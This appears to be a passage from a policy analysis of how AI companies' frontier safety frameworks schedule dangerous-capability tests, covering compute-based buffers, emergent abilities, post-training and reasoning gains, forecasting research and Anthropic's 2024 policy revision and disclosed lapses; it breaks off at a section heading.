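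Because the framework links the alarm to the next round of tests, the buffer has to be at least as large as the interval. Google DeepMind's figures met that minimum if only compute was growing and everything else went perfectly. OpenAI's stated testing schedule was more frequent, but the company gave no figure that outsiders could use to check whether its alarm would come early enough.

Dragan and colleagues pointed to research behind the framework on measuring how close a model is to succeeding at a task it still fails, and on predictions from expert forecasters. If testers had a measure of closeness as well as a pass or fail result, they could bring the next check forward for a model that had nearly passed.

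Google DeepMind was less definite about what it would do after an alarm. It would draw up a response plan and, if safeguards were not ready, either pause development or release, or take other steps such as introducing more precise tests. More precise tests make sense when the alarm comes early, but they help much less in the worst case, where the model has already reached the threshold and needs the safeguards immediately.

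### Magic and NAVER

Magic, a start-up building AI models for programming, used a test score to trigger its first serious checks. According to METR, Magic promised to add a full set of dangerous-capability tests to its policy once one of its models scored above 50 percent on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, at the end of a training run. It would do this before developing its models much further or releasing them, and would halt development if the tests were not ready in time.

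A policy like this suits a company whose models are well behind the leading ones, because it avoids expensive tests that the models would almost certainly fail. But Magic measured the score only after a run had finished, so a model could go from 30 percent to 80 percent in a single run without Magic knowing until the end. Programming skill is also an indirect guide to some of the dangers Magic listed, such as help with biological weapons. Clark (2024), a co-founder of Anthropic, saw value in such policies in his newsletter *Import AI 378*, because companies often discover what a system can do only after releasing it, and committing beforehand makes them do some of the testing earlier.

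The Korean internet company NAVER chose a schedule closer to Google DeepMind's. It aimed to test its most advanced AI systems every three months, or sooner if their "performance" rose sixfold (NAVER, 2024). The schedule covered only the risk of losing control of an AI system. For misuse, NAVER sorted systems by their purpose and their need for safeguards.

NAVER did not define a sixfold rise in performance, but suggested that the amount of computing could serve as an indicator. In the earlier invented example of a scaling law, six times the compute reduces a model's prediction error by only about 9 percent. If NAVER meant compute, its extra check could come within a single training run. If it meant a sixfold rise in some test score, a model that already scored above 17 percent could never trigger the check.

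The three-month limit would usually come first, because a model would reach NAVER's sixfold limit sooner only if it improved much faster than the trend of about 1.7-fold in three months. Checking at whichever limit comes first is sensible, but NAVER gave no buffer. The successor policy, NAVER's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026), contains neither limit.

The table compares the schedules that the five companies published in 2023 and 2024, leaving out Anthropic's October 2024 revision.

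| Framework | Compute step | Time step | Buffer | Remaining margin | Firmness of wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4x | 3 months, for fine-tuning and tools | 6x | 1.5x | Commitment |
| OpenAI beta, December 2023 | Over 2x, or a major breakthrough | Monthly report | None stated | Unknown | "Will" |
| Google DeepMind 1.0, May 2024 | 6x | 3 months of fine-tuning progress | 6x or 3 months | 1.0x, or less if both advance | "Aiming to" |
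| Magic, mid-2024 | None; a score above 50% on a coding test | None for tests | None stated | Unknown | "Will" |
| NAVER, August 2024 | 6x "performance" | 3 months | None stated | Unknown | "Our goal is" |

The margins assume perfect elicitation and no training during the tests. Anthropic's also leaves out any later gains from fine-tuning and tools.

### Schedules without a compute step

By early 2025, several more companies had frameworks, and most tied their checks to stages of development. METR quotes Amazon as promising to test its models during training, before release, and again before any major update that could meaningfully increase their abilities. Meta planned to test an early saved version of a model, then run deeper tests if the first results warranted them. Neither passage limits how much a model may improve between stages. A developer making a much larger model than its last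 one could test at every stage and still see a very large jump in capability from one test to the next.

Microsoft planned quick tests during the main training run, after it, and before release. It would repeat them at least every six months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. If a model showed leading-edge abilities, Microsoft would assess it more deeply. The six-month limit is double Anthropic's original three months, so these gains could build up unnoticed for twice as long. If three months of progress is equivalent to a 1.3-fold rise in effective compute, six months is equivalent to about a 1.7-fold rise, which would exceed a 1.5-fold margin.

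G42, a technology group in the United Arab Emirates, announced a framework on 6 February 2025 that relies partly on other companies' tests (G42, 2025). According to the passage that METR quotes, G42 would presume a model safe if it scored lower on relevant public tests than another company's model that evaluators had found to be definitely below the danger threshold. This saves a company with weaker models from repeating expensive tests. But if the other company's testers failed to draw out their model's full ability, G42 could wrongly presume its own model safe. A G42 model could also be more dangerous than its public scores suggest if its training had focused on biology or hacking.

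## Does a fixed step of compute bring a fixed step of capability?

Anthropic tested at every fourfold rise in effective compute, OpenAI at every doubling and Google DeepMind at every sixfold rise. These steps are useful only if a model's dangerous abilities grow by a roughly predictable amount over each one. Anthropic had reason to doubt this when it chose its numbers. Nineteen months earlier, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic had reported in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) that a model's ability at a particular task can rise abruptly. Anthropic's policy cites the paper.

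### Smooth averages and abrupt tasks

Prediction error falls smoothly as compute increases, and Ganguli and colleagues found that larger models also tend to do better on average across many tasks. Performance on any single task is less predictable. Their paper compares this to the weather, where a seasonal average is easier to predict than conditions on any one day.

Their clearest example is three-digit addition by GPT-3. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable values in a model) got less than 1 percent of the sums right. The version with 13 billion got 8 percent right, and the one with 175 billion got 80 percent. OpenAI trained every version on the same amount of text, so compute grew in proportion to size. It rose about 13.5-fold between the last two versions, slightly less than two of Anthropic's fourfold steps. A tester on Anthropic's schedule would have had one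 check in between, at about 52 billion parameters. If the score rose evenly with each doubling, a model of that size would have scored about 46 percent, but there was no such version of GPT-3.

Google's program-writing models improved sharply over a smaller step. When their size roughly doubled, from 68 to 138 billion parameters, the share of their programs that solved a given problem rose from 6 to 13 percent. The previous hundredfold increase in size had brought very little improvement. If Google trained both models on the same amount of text, compute also roughly doubled, which is about one of OpenAI's twofold steps.

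*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) collects dozens of such cases. It defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so it can't be predicted by extending the smaller models' scores. The compute needed ranges from about 9 × 10^19 operations, for adding eight-digit numbers with written working, to 2.5 × 10^24, for a test of word meaning. *T*, the compute at which a model reaches a threshold, can therefore differ by a factor of about 28,000 between skills.

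*T* differed between developers even for the same skill. On one set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 began to score well above chance at about 2 × 10^22 operations, while Google's LaMDA needed about 10^23, five times as much. If a developer had set a sixfold buffer using LaMDA's results and its own models had behaved like GPT-3, its actual buffer would have been only 1.2-fold (6 ÷ 5).

The word-meaning test also shows how people can misinterpret a model's failure. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance on it, and OpenAI's researchers suggested that a different model design might help. Google later got above chance with the same general design by using about ten times as much compute, which is less than two fourfold steps. A developer whose models fail at a dangerous task could make the same mistake and conclude that they are fundamentally unsuited to it.

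### Does the scoring create the jumps?

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that models often improve smoothly and that researchers create the apparent jump in capability by scoring answers as all or nothing.

Their model starts from the loss on each token (a word or piece of a word). If the loss is *L*, the chance of getting one token right is *p* = e^(−*L*), which rises smoothly as the loss falls. An answer that needs *n* correct tokens has a chance of roughly *p*^*n* of being fully correct, if the errors are independent. When *n* is large, a gentle rise in *p* produces a steep rise in the chance of a correct answer.

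A task with ten steps, all of which have to succeed, works the same way:

| Success on each step | Success on all ten steps |
|---|---|
| 80% | 11% |
| 85% | 20% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

Measuring single steps would show steady progress from 80 to 95 percent, while measuring whole tasks would show success rising more than fivefold.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of requiring a perfect answer, the jump became a smooth improvement. When they kept the strict scoring but used many more questions, the small models scored above zero. They also found that more than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit.

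A developer that wants early warning can score the steps of a task separately and watch the scores improve. It can also run more attempts. A model that succeeds on 65 percent of steps will complete a ten-step task only 1.3 percent of the time. Anthropic's five placeholder tasks, at ten tries each, would have allowed at most fifty attempts, and testers would have about an even chance of seeing no success in that many.

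But the explanation doesn't make the jump harmless. An attacker who needs ten steps in a row to work cares about the rise from 11 to 60 percent. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) note in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that, for policy in general, the measure people care about may itself be all or nothing.

Scoring also doesn't explain every jump. Wei and colleagues had already called it an incomplete explanation, because some jumps occur on multiple-choice tasks, where errors cannot build up over a long answer. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that multiple-choice marking is abrupt too, since a model gets credit only when it rates the right answer above the others. Du, Zeng and colleagues tested this in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). On two large sets of exam questions, they measured the probability that models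 gave to the right answer, which can change gradually. That probability still turned sharply upward once prediction error had fallen below a certain point.

Later work supports both sides. *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) reports results for 19 models on multi-step problems. Scores stayed near zero up to a certain amount of training compute, then rose sharply between two neighbouring models. The paper suggests that errors accumulating over the steps could explain this, as in the ten-step example. Judging by the two models' sizes and amounts of training text, the second used only about 1.3 times the compute of the first. They came from different companies, so much of the difference may come from their data and methods, but a schedule based on training compute would still treat them as nearly the same.

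As of November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites several studies that found sharp changes, both on measures that can register gradual improvement and inside models during a single training run. It attributes some reported jumps to scoring, but not all. A developer cannot tell in advance whether a dangerous ability will improve gradually or jump, so it would be unwise to assume gradual improvement.

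### Why loss is a weak yardstick for particular skills

Anthropic had proposed tracking effective compute through measures such as loss on a test set. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see how often loss predicts scores. Only 18, or 39 percent, improved smoothly and predictably. The other 28 included sudden breakthroughs, but also tasks where scores were noisy, showed no trend or got worse, so the result doesn't mean that most abilities arrive as jumps. A developer should still check how scores change with loss on each task before relying on that relationship.

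When models appear to improve also depends on the test set used to measure loss. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on web text, models trained on the RedPajama text collection appeared to improve sooner on one question-answering task than models trained on another collection, C4. When they measured loss on computer code, the order reversed. A company that tracked effective compute by loss could therefore get a different schedule of checks with a different test set.

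*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review of what small training runs can reveal about large ones, describes a more encouraging finding. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that models with the same loss had matching abilities, even when their size and design differed, as long as their training data was the same. This supports using loss to time the checks within a single training run. It helps less between generations of models, because a developer may well change the data.

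### Gains that need almost no training

A model can also get much better at the ten-step task without new training. Suppose the model that succeeds on 80 percent of steps has a tool that detects a failed step and lets it try once more. If the two tries are independent, its success per step rises to 1 − 0.2², or 96 percent, and its success on the whole task rises from 11 to 66 percent. This gain is slightly larger than the gain from training the model to succeed on 95 percent of steps.

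Three months after Anthropic published its policy, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimated the size of such gains using a new measure, the compute-equivalent gain. To calculate it, researchers test a model trained with compute *C*, add the enhancement and test it again. They then estimate *C′*, the compute that would have produced the improved score without the enhancement. The gain is *C′* ÷ *C*. If a model with a web browser matches a browserless model trained with five times as much compute, the gain is 5.

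Most of the enhancements studied had gains above 5, and several had gains above 20. In one case, a model with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 solutions to each maths problem and a second model picked the most promising. Together they beat a model with 175 billion parameters, for a gain of more than 26. In another, GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on a programming test when an agent program let it plan, test its code and learn from its errors. That gain was more than 10, though each answer needed about 80 times as much computing. Extra training usually took less than 1 percent of the computing used in the original run.

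These numbers are large compared with Anthropic's worst-case remaining margin of 1.5. A fivefold gain is more than three times that margin, and would leave a finished model with only 1.2-fold (6 ÷ 5) of its full sixfold buffer. A twentyfold gain is more than three times the full buffer.

However, the comparison makes the buffer look worse than it was. Testers can use known enhancements during a check, and Davidson and colleagues urged them to use the best available. Anthropic's threshold already allowed for cheap, known enhancements, so the buffer had to cover only those that testers missed or that people invented later. If new techniques brought a twentyfold gain spread evenly over three years, capability would grow about 1.28-fold per quarter, which would fit within the margin at each three-monthly check if nothing else used it up. But a single technique can bring most of the gain at once.

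There are also reasons to doubt the estimates. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on published results, which may come from tests chosen to favour the methods being studied. On some tests, extra training compute helps so little that almost any improvement looks enormous when expressed as compute. One calculation gave a gain of 1.2 million on a maths test, and Davidson and colleagues called some of the figures in that set implausibly high. Most enhancements also help with only some tasks, so a gain of 20 in arithmetic is weak evidence of a gain in biology. Even if the typical figure were half as large, it would still exceed 1.5.

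Davidson and colleagues saw these gains as a reason for a safety buffer and cited Anthropic's policy as an example. They did not calculate how large the buffer should be. They also noted that larger models often benefit more from enhancements, so a buffer based on today's gains might be too small for the next generation of models.

### Early warning from weaker models

If a dangerous ability might arrive suddenly, testers need warning signs before ordinary test scores start to rise. Google DeepMind had pointed to research on measuring how close a model is to succeeding at a task it still fails. In November 2024, Snell and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, tried a different approach.

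Researchers found that fine-tuning on a task lets weaker models succeed at it, and that using more examples lets even weaker models succeed. They fine-tuned weak models on different numbers of examples and, for each number, recorded the loss at which the models began to beat chance. They then extended the trend back towards a handful of examples to predict when models would begin to succeed without fine-tuning.

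They modelled the score as *A* × max(*E* − *L*, 0) + *B*, where *L* is the model's loss, *B* is the score from guessing, *E* is the loss at which improvement begins, and *A* is how fast the score rises as the loss falls below *E*. They found that *E* changes with the number of fine-tuning examples *D* roughly as *k* × (log *D*)^*α* + *C*, where *k*, *α* and *C* are constants fitted to the results.

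Snell and colleagues tried this on four standard tests where they already knew when the ability had appeared. They predicted the loss at which it appeared to within 0.1 on all four, and often much more closely. In some cases they could do so using only models with a quarter of the compute that the ability required.

A fourfold warning is impressive, but it only just covers Anthropic's fourfold interval. If one check comes slightly too early to give the warning, the next comes when the ability is already appearing, so the margin is 4 ÷ 4 = 1.0. With OpenAI's twofold interval, the margin would be 2. An error of 0.1 in loss can also mean a large difference in compute. In the invented scaling law used earlier, a model with a loss of 2.34 would have used about 2.4 times less compute than the four units that gave a loss of 2.24.

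The method also needs training examples for each ability, often at least a few hundred. Good examples are easy to collect for school mathematics but much harder for a long cyberattack or a pathogen, where collecting them could itself be dangerous. The method predicts when improvement starts, but not how quickly a model will go from its first successes to being dangerous. It would work best alongside a buffer, to help decide how early a warning should trigger.

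### Reasoning models and the compute yardstick

In September 2024, OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI improved this reasoning with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Users could get better answers by letting the model reason for longer. Neither reinforcement learning nor longer reasoning requires a larger pretraining run.

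*Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, applies the compute-equivalent measure to reasoning models. Epoch AI fitted a curve relating pretraining compute to test scores for earlier models, then used it to estimate how much compute the older kind of model would have needed to match its reasoning counterpart. On a test of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much pretraining compute to match o1. Across several maths and science tests and two companies' models, the central estimate was about 10 times, with a range from 1 to 100. Epoch AI thought the reasoning models had most likely used less than 20 percent more training compute than their counterparts.

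Suppose a model is just under Anthropic's alarm at *T*/6. Its developer then adds reasoning training that improves the model as much as a tenfold increase in compute would, using only 20 percent more training compute. The model is now at about 1.7 times the threshold *T*. But its raw training compute has grown only 1.2-fold, so it would not trigger a check set at a twofold, fourfold or sixfold increase.

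Effective compute, as Anthropic defined it, should include such a gain. But the gain would barely change the model's loss on ordinary text, so a developer would need scores on reasoning tasks to measure it, and would therefore have to test the model to learn whether a test was due. The developer would eventually find the gain at the three-monthly check, but only after the model had passed the threshold.

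Capability checks are even harder to schedule around longer thinking. For Anthropic's Claude models, Epoch AI attributed roughly half of the gain to training and half to thinking time. If the total gain is tenfold, each contributes about 3.2-fold, because the two multiply. A user who raises the thinking limit on a finished model could exceed a 1.5-fold margin, unless the testers had allowed at least as much thinking.

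These estimates are rough because Epoch AI had few models to compare and had to guess which older models some of the reasoning models were built on. About 10 percent of the tests it examined showed essentially no improvement, and the largest gains came in subjects such as maths, where a computer can easily check answers. It is unclear how much of this carries over to dangerous tasks, since working attack code, for example, is easy to check but a laboratory procedure is not.

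Whether reasoning training creates new abilities or draws out existing ones also matters, because better elicitation might have revealed existing ones before the training. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) gives evidence of both. Short training mainly taught the model to present its answers in the expected format, which made existing ability more usable. But over 2,000 more steps, accuracy on maths rose from 30 to 41 percent even under lenient marking that ignored format, so the extra training produced ability that the model did not have before.

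By 2025, capability could rise while training compute fell. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it focused on post-training a smaller model. If a developer based its checks only on training compute, a successor like GPT-5 would not trigger one.

Converting better methods into effective compute does not settle the question either, because researchers disagree about how fast methods improve. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, lists three estimates of the yearly improvement in training efficiency, all about threefold to fourfold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates that the compute needed to match a given level of ability might fall sixtyfold a year. Developers catching up can learn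 from those ahead, so progress at the frontier may be slower. Still, with no growth in raw compute, a year of progress would count as less than one fourfold step at the threefold rate and nearly three at the sixtyfold rate.

### How well forecasts have done since 2025

A buffer in compute would be easier to defend if researchers could forecast specific abilities from compute. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six forecasting methods using 38 models and six tests. They fitted each method to older models and checked its predictions against newer ones. Predicting the leading models' scores directly from training compute gave a typical error of about 12 percentage points. The best method, with a typical error of about 8 points, used the release date to estimate a general ability score and predicted the test result from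 that.

So forecasts based on release date were more accurate than those based on compute, perhaps because release date also reflects better methods. But the forecasts were short, some covering only two months, so they provide little evidence about errors over longer periods.

Pimpale and colleagues then made forecasts for AI agents, including one for Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. They expected well-equipped agents to solve 90 percent of the challenges around December 2026, with a 95 percent range from April 2026 to April 2029. They cite an estimate that the compute used in large training runs doubles about every nine months. At that rate, compute would grow sixteenfold over the three years in that range, well over twice a sixfold buffer.

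The same model could also score very differently depending on its tools. With a simple setup, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 percent of the problems in SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults. The best public setup known to use the model solved 62 percent. The difference in setup added 29 points, far more than the forecasting error. The forecasts also left out o1-style reasoning, which the paper warned might make progress faster.

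Results from 2026 show better predictions for some kinds of ability. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the best scores developers could reach from a given amount of pretraining compute. For each of six tests, it fits a curve meant to have 98 percent of models on or below it, then checks that curve against newer models. On four tests, the share of newer models on or below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the target. In competition mathematics, newer models kept scoring above the curve.

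This suggests that compute can set a fairly stable ceiling on some skills for a while. But Zhang and colleagues compared newer and older models only within the same range of compute, while a developer choosing a buffer needs to know about a model larger than any it has tested. The researchers also found that models that had only been pretrained were already near the ceiling on knowledge tests but well below it in maths and in following instructions. If dangerous skills follow this pattern, a check midway through training will reveal more about what a model knows than about how well it could eventually plan an attack.

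*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes another method with smaller errors, a neural network that predicts a model's future scores from its earlier ones and from detailed loss data. Its average error over 66 tasks was 2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard curve. But missing a 60-point jump on one task would add only 0.9 points to the average, so a low average could hide a dangerous exception. The method also relies on past scores, which provide little information when a model has so far failed every attempt.

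Outsiders have little data on how capability changes with compute. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) found seven AI systems with both an estimate of training compute and a time horizon from METR. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the system completes half the time. Costa found no compute estimate for any of the closed models from 2026 in the sample. Developers know their own compute, so they could study the relationship privately, but the public can't check whether a fourfold increase in compute still brings the same gain in capability as it did in 2023.

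### What a buffer in compute can and cannot bound

The estimates above can be put beside the extra training compute that each gain requires:

| Source of the gain | Size, as an equivalent rise in training compute | Extra training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Larger run, same methods and data | Set by the developer | The same |
| Typical post-training enhancement, 2023 | Over 5x | Usually under 1% |
| Reasoning training and longer thinking | About 10x, with a range of 1x to 100x | Probably under 20% |
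| A year of better training methods | 3x to 4x, or 60x in MIRI's catch-up estimate | None |

A compute-based buffer works best for the first row, where a developer makes a run larger but keeps its methods and data the same. The developer can stop at a chosen point and test. If it has also measured how the relevant skill grows with compute, it can set the alert threshold early enough. Even a steep rise is manageable if testers score the separate steps of a task and work out the curve before the model reaches the steep part.

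The buffer gives much weaker protection against an ability that shows no early progress on any measure the testers have. A sixfold buffer might be plenty or far too little, and the testers would find out only afterwards. A larger buffer improves the odds but doesn't remove that uncertainty.

For the other three rows, the developer may never reach the compute level that triggers a check. Testing at every twofold increase in compute instead of every fourfold increase would not catch a tenfold gain that requires only 20 percent more compute. The developer would have to test again whenever it changed its training method, its tools or the time a model may spend thinking, even if its compute had barely increased.

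## October 2024: Anthropic drops the fixed buffer and lengthens the interval

In June 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved 64 percent of the problems in the company's own test of coding agents, where a model has to fix a bug or add a feature in an existing codebase. Claude 3 Opus, its strongest model until then, had solved 38 percent. According to Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum*, the new model still fell short of the fourfold rise in effective compute that would have required a full round of tests. Four months later, Anthropic rewrote its policy, keeping the fourfold step but doubling the time interval and dropping the sixfold buffer.

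### A year under the fourfold rule

Anthropic ran its full tests only on Opus, the largest of the three Claude 3 models, and gave all three the same ASL-2 rating. Testing only the largest model saves effort and is safe as long as that model is also the most capable in every dangerous field.

Opus was clearly below the autonomy alarm, but its hacking results took more judgement. To reach the hacking alarm, a model had to succeed at least once in five tries in two of six classes of expert-level task, and Anthropic's security researchers had to see an expert's intuition in its work. Anthropic reported that Opus scored 30 percent on one task, but only with substantial hints, and that the company's advisers were not concerned. Opus made no meaningful progress on any of the tasks without hints, though with detailed ones it often wrote an attack script that was a few corrections away from working.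 Barnes had suggested using the gap between succeeding with help and succeeding alone as a buffer, and here that gap showed roughly how far Opus was from the alarm.

Anthropic's staff also estimated the chance that Opus would set off an alarm after three more months of better elicitation, with no further pretraining. They put it at 30 percent for the autonomy alarm, 30 percent for at least one of the weapons alarms and 5 percent for hacking, according to figures a reader quoted in the LessWrong discussion of *Anthropic reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy*. If the three outcomes were independent, the chance of at least one alarm would be about 53 percent.

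The reader asked how high such a figure would have to be before Anthropic treated the alarm as already triggered. A staff member who had contributed to the estimates answered that it was reasonable to carry on almost regardless of the figure. They wrote that the alarm was set well below the danger, so reaching it would require the company to pause but would not mean that the model was dangerous. They also warned that tying a pause to the forecasts would distort them, presumably because forecasters would have a reason to lower their numbers. Their own forecasts were for the next round's tests, which did not exist yet, while some colleagues might have had the current tests in mind.

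Anthropic tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release even though its policy did not require this. It set "thresholds of concern" in advance for each field and planned to convene a council of staff and outside experts if the model exceeded one. The UK's AI Safety Institute also tested the model, and METR did an initial exploration of its autonomy. Anthropic reported that the model was more capable than Opus in the risky fields but did not exceed any of the thresholds. It did not publish the scores or say how close they came to the thresholds.

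That October, Anthropic announced an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Neither triggered the full protocol.

| Model | Announced | Full protocol required? | Programming-agent test | Graduate science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | Yes | 38% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | No | 64% | 59% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | October 2024 | No | 78% | 65% |
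| Claude 3.5 Haiku | October 2024 | No | 74% | 42% |

In seven months, the best score on the programming test doubled without any model triggering the compute rule. The test matters for safety because Anthropic was by then using similar programming tasks to check for autonomy. Haiku scored lower than Opus on the science questions but almost twice as high on the programming test, so it would look like a step back or a large jump depending on which test Anthropic used to estimate effective compute.

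These models were probably still safe to release. Anthropic caught the improvement because it habitually tested models before each major release, but its fourfold rule would not have required testing any of the three.

### Four lapses

When it published the new policy, Anthropic also disclosed four ways in which it had fallen short of the old one.

Anthropic had finished its most recent round of tests three days after the three-month limit. The delay hardly mattered, because even if three months of progress in fine-tuning and tools were equivalent to a 1.3-fold rise in effective compute, three days would add less than 1 percent. Anthropic said its teams had used the time to improve their elicitation, which made the tests better.

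Anthropic had also replaced the five placeholder tasks in its autonomy test without first changing the policy. It considered the new tasks a better test, and thought the old policy was ambiguous about whether the change required a formal revision.

The third, more serious lapse was that some tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or keeping the best of several answers (best-of-N). In the maths example from Davidson and colleagues, choosing the best of many answers helped more than a 26-fold increase in training compute would have. The gain on a biology or hacking test might be far smaller, but even a gain equal to doubling training compute would exceed the 1.5-fold margin that the old schedule could leave for weak elicitation and post-training gains together.

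Finally, Anthropic had not designed its tests in one unnamed field to provide the sixfold buffer. It explained that it could not confidently predict a buffer with its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. It thought this posed minimal risk because capabilities were, for the time being, improving fairly smoothly with scale. This reasoning is a little hard to reconcile with its statement five months earlier that each new generation of models had emergent capabilities.

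Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these lapses, since outsiders could hardly have found most of them. The last lapse matters most for the overall design, because it means the sixfold figure was a goal rather than a measured distance in at least one field.

### When version 2.0 requires a full test

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), usually called version 2.0, took effect on 15 October 2024 and splits testing into two stages. A preliminary assessment checks whether a model is "notably more capable" than the last one to go through a comprehensive assessment. If it isn't, no further testing is necessary.

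A model counts as notably more capable if it meets either of two conditions:

- It performs better on automated tests in risky fields by an amount equivalent to a fourfold or larger rise in effective compute.
- Six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods have built up since the last comprehensive assessment.

The Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, can also order a comprehensive assessment at any time.

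The first condition resembles the old rule, but Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining on a weighted mix of material related to its thresholds, such as coding and science. This should be more informative than prediction error on ordinary text. A weighted mix can still hide a jump in one field, as it might for a model like Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the method measures only the pretrained model. Anthropic called the method an open research question and said it might switch to another measure.

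The second condition therefore has to cover gains from later training and tools. Anthropic measured these gains in months because it had no way to estimate their size, so two months with a breakthrough like reasoning training would count the same as two months without one. OpenAI had introduced o1, which was trained to reason, a month earlier.

Anthropic said it should "ideally" finish the comprehensive assessment and the decision that follows within about a month of a model becoming notably more capable. Training can continue during that month. The old policy had no such target.

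### The case that a model is far enough away

In a four-part comprehensive assessment, Anthropic has to show that a model is unlikely to reach any capability threshold without surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements.

The testers first argue that they have identified the most likely and most serious ways someone could misuse the model or lose control of it. Then they run tests and check that any failures come from the model's limits and not from a badly designed test. They must also show that someone with a realistic attacker's resources could not draw out enough dangerous ability. For this they use versions of the model without safety training, and do at least some fine-tuning to help it follow instructions, use tools and refuse less often. Finally, they forecast how much the results will rise before the next comprehensive assessment because of further training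 and better elicitation.

Anthropic puts all this in a Capability Report, where it has to argue that the threshold is "sufficiently far away". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the argument succeeds. If they accept it and choose to release the model, they send the report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on policy changes.

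If the report doesn't show that the model is below the threshold, Anthropic must treat the model as though it had passed it. This is stricter than the old policy in one respect. The old policy cleared any model that scored below the alarm, even if the test was poor. Now a poor test should count against the model, because it leaves the company unable to show that the model is safe. Anthropic expected that it might spend a long time unable to either confirm or rule out a danger. In May 2025 it activated its ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 without having confirmed the danger, because it could not rule it out.

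Version 2.0 also turned the autonomy test into a checkpoint. Passing a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours no longer triggers stronger safeguards automatically. Instead, Anthropic starts testing whether the model has a more dangerous ability, either fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company or dramatically speeding up AI progress. Anthropic presumes that a model that can't pass the checkpoint can do neither. Like the 2023 alarm, the checkpoint uses easier tasks to leave some distance before the threshold, but Anthropic did not estimate that distance in effective compute.

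### Why Anthropic gave up the numbers

Anthropic said that testing every three months had forced its teams to prioritize frequent evaluations over more thorough testing and better methods. The late round supports this, because a few extra days had noticeably improved the elicitation. For a finished model, testing less often but more thoroughly could well be a good trade. Post-training gains build up unmeasured for another three months, but if testers can use that time to uncover more capability than those gains add, they get a more accurate picture of the danger, though a later one.

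Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer, writing that the science of evaluations was "not currently mature enough to make confident predictions about the precise buffer". It also dropped the rule that testers should allow for improvements that used up to 1 percent of training compute, since new research could make such specifics obsolete. It no longer wanted the board to approve its tests in advance, because the best ones changed so often.

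The admission about the buffer is accurate, since compute predicts particular skills poorly, but it doesn't justify having no number at all. Engineers usually add a larger safety factor when they are unsure how strong a bridge is. Anthropic could likewise have kept sixfold as a provisional minimum, or raised it, while saying openly that the figure was a guess. The drawback is that staff would then have had to certify a distance they couldn't measure, as the fourth lapse illustrates. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still says that the company cannot specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

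### A forecast in place of the buffer

The forecasts in version 2.0 are informal estimates of how much widely available elicitation techniques may improve and how the model will do on the same tasks when the next round of testing begins.

Suppose a model passes 20 percent of a set of tasks and the testers think 50 percent would be worrying. They can argue that the model is far enough below that level if they expect its score to reach 30 percent by the next round, but not if they expect 48 percent. This method has an advantage over the sixfold buffer because testers don't have to convert a test score into effective compute.

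But the argument depends on accurate forecasts. In the programming test, the top score rose from 38 to 64 percent in about three months. A forecast of 50 percent would have missed more than half of the increase. Anthropic wrote that it aimed to improve its forecasts "so that they can be relied upon for risk judgments", which implies that they weren't yet reliable enough. The warning in the LessWrong discussion about distorted forecasts applies here too. In May 2024 the forecasts mainly helped Anthropic set research priorities, but from October they were part of the case for releasing a model.

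If a model is "just barely below" a threshold, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer may limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase in effective compute until the ASL-3 measures are ready. For example, a model that would reach the threshold with 1.5 times as much effective compute would stay below it under a limit of 1.4 times, but could overshoot it under the fourfold limit. This is a good rule, but it is optional, and the officer would need to know roughly how far the model was from the threshold.

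Once a model needs ASL-3 security that isn't in place, Anthropic also compares any new model in training with the earlier one, and pauses training if the new model becomes equally capable. This effectively allows no increase in capability over the earlier model, which is far tighter than a fourfold step, but the rule applies only after Anthropic has recognised the danger.

### How large the buffer would now have to be

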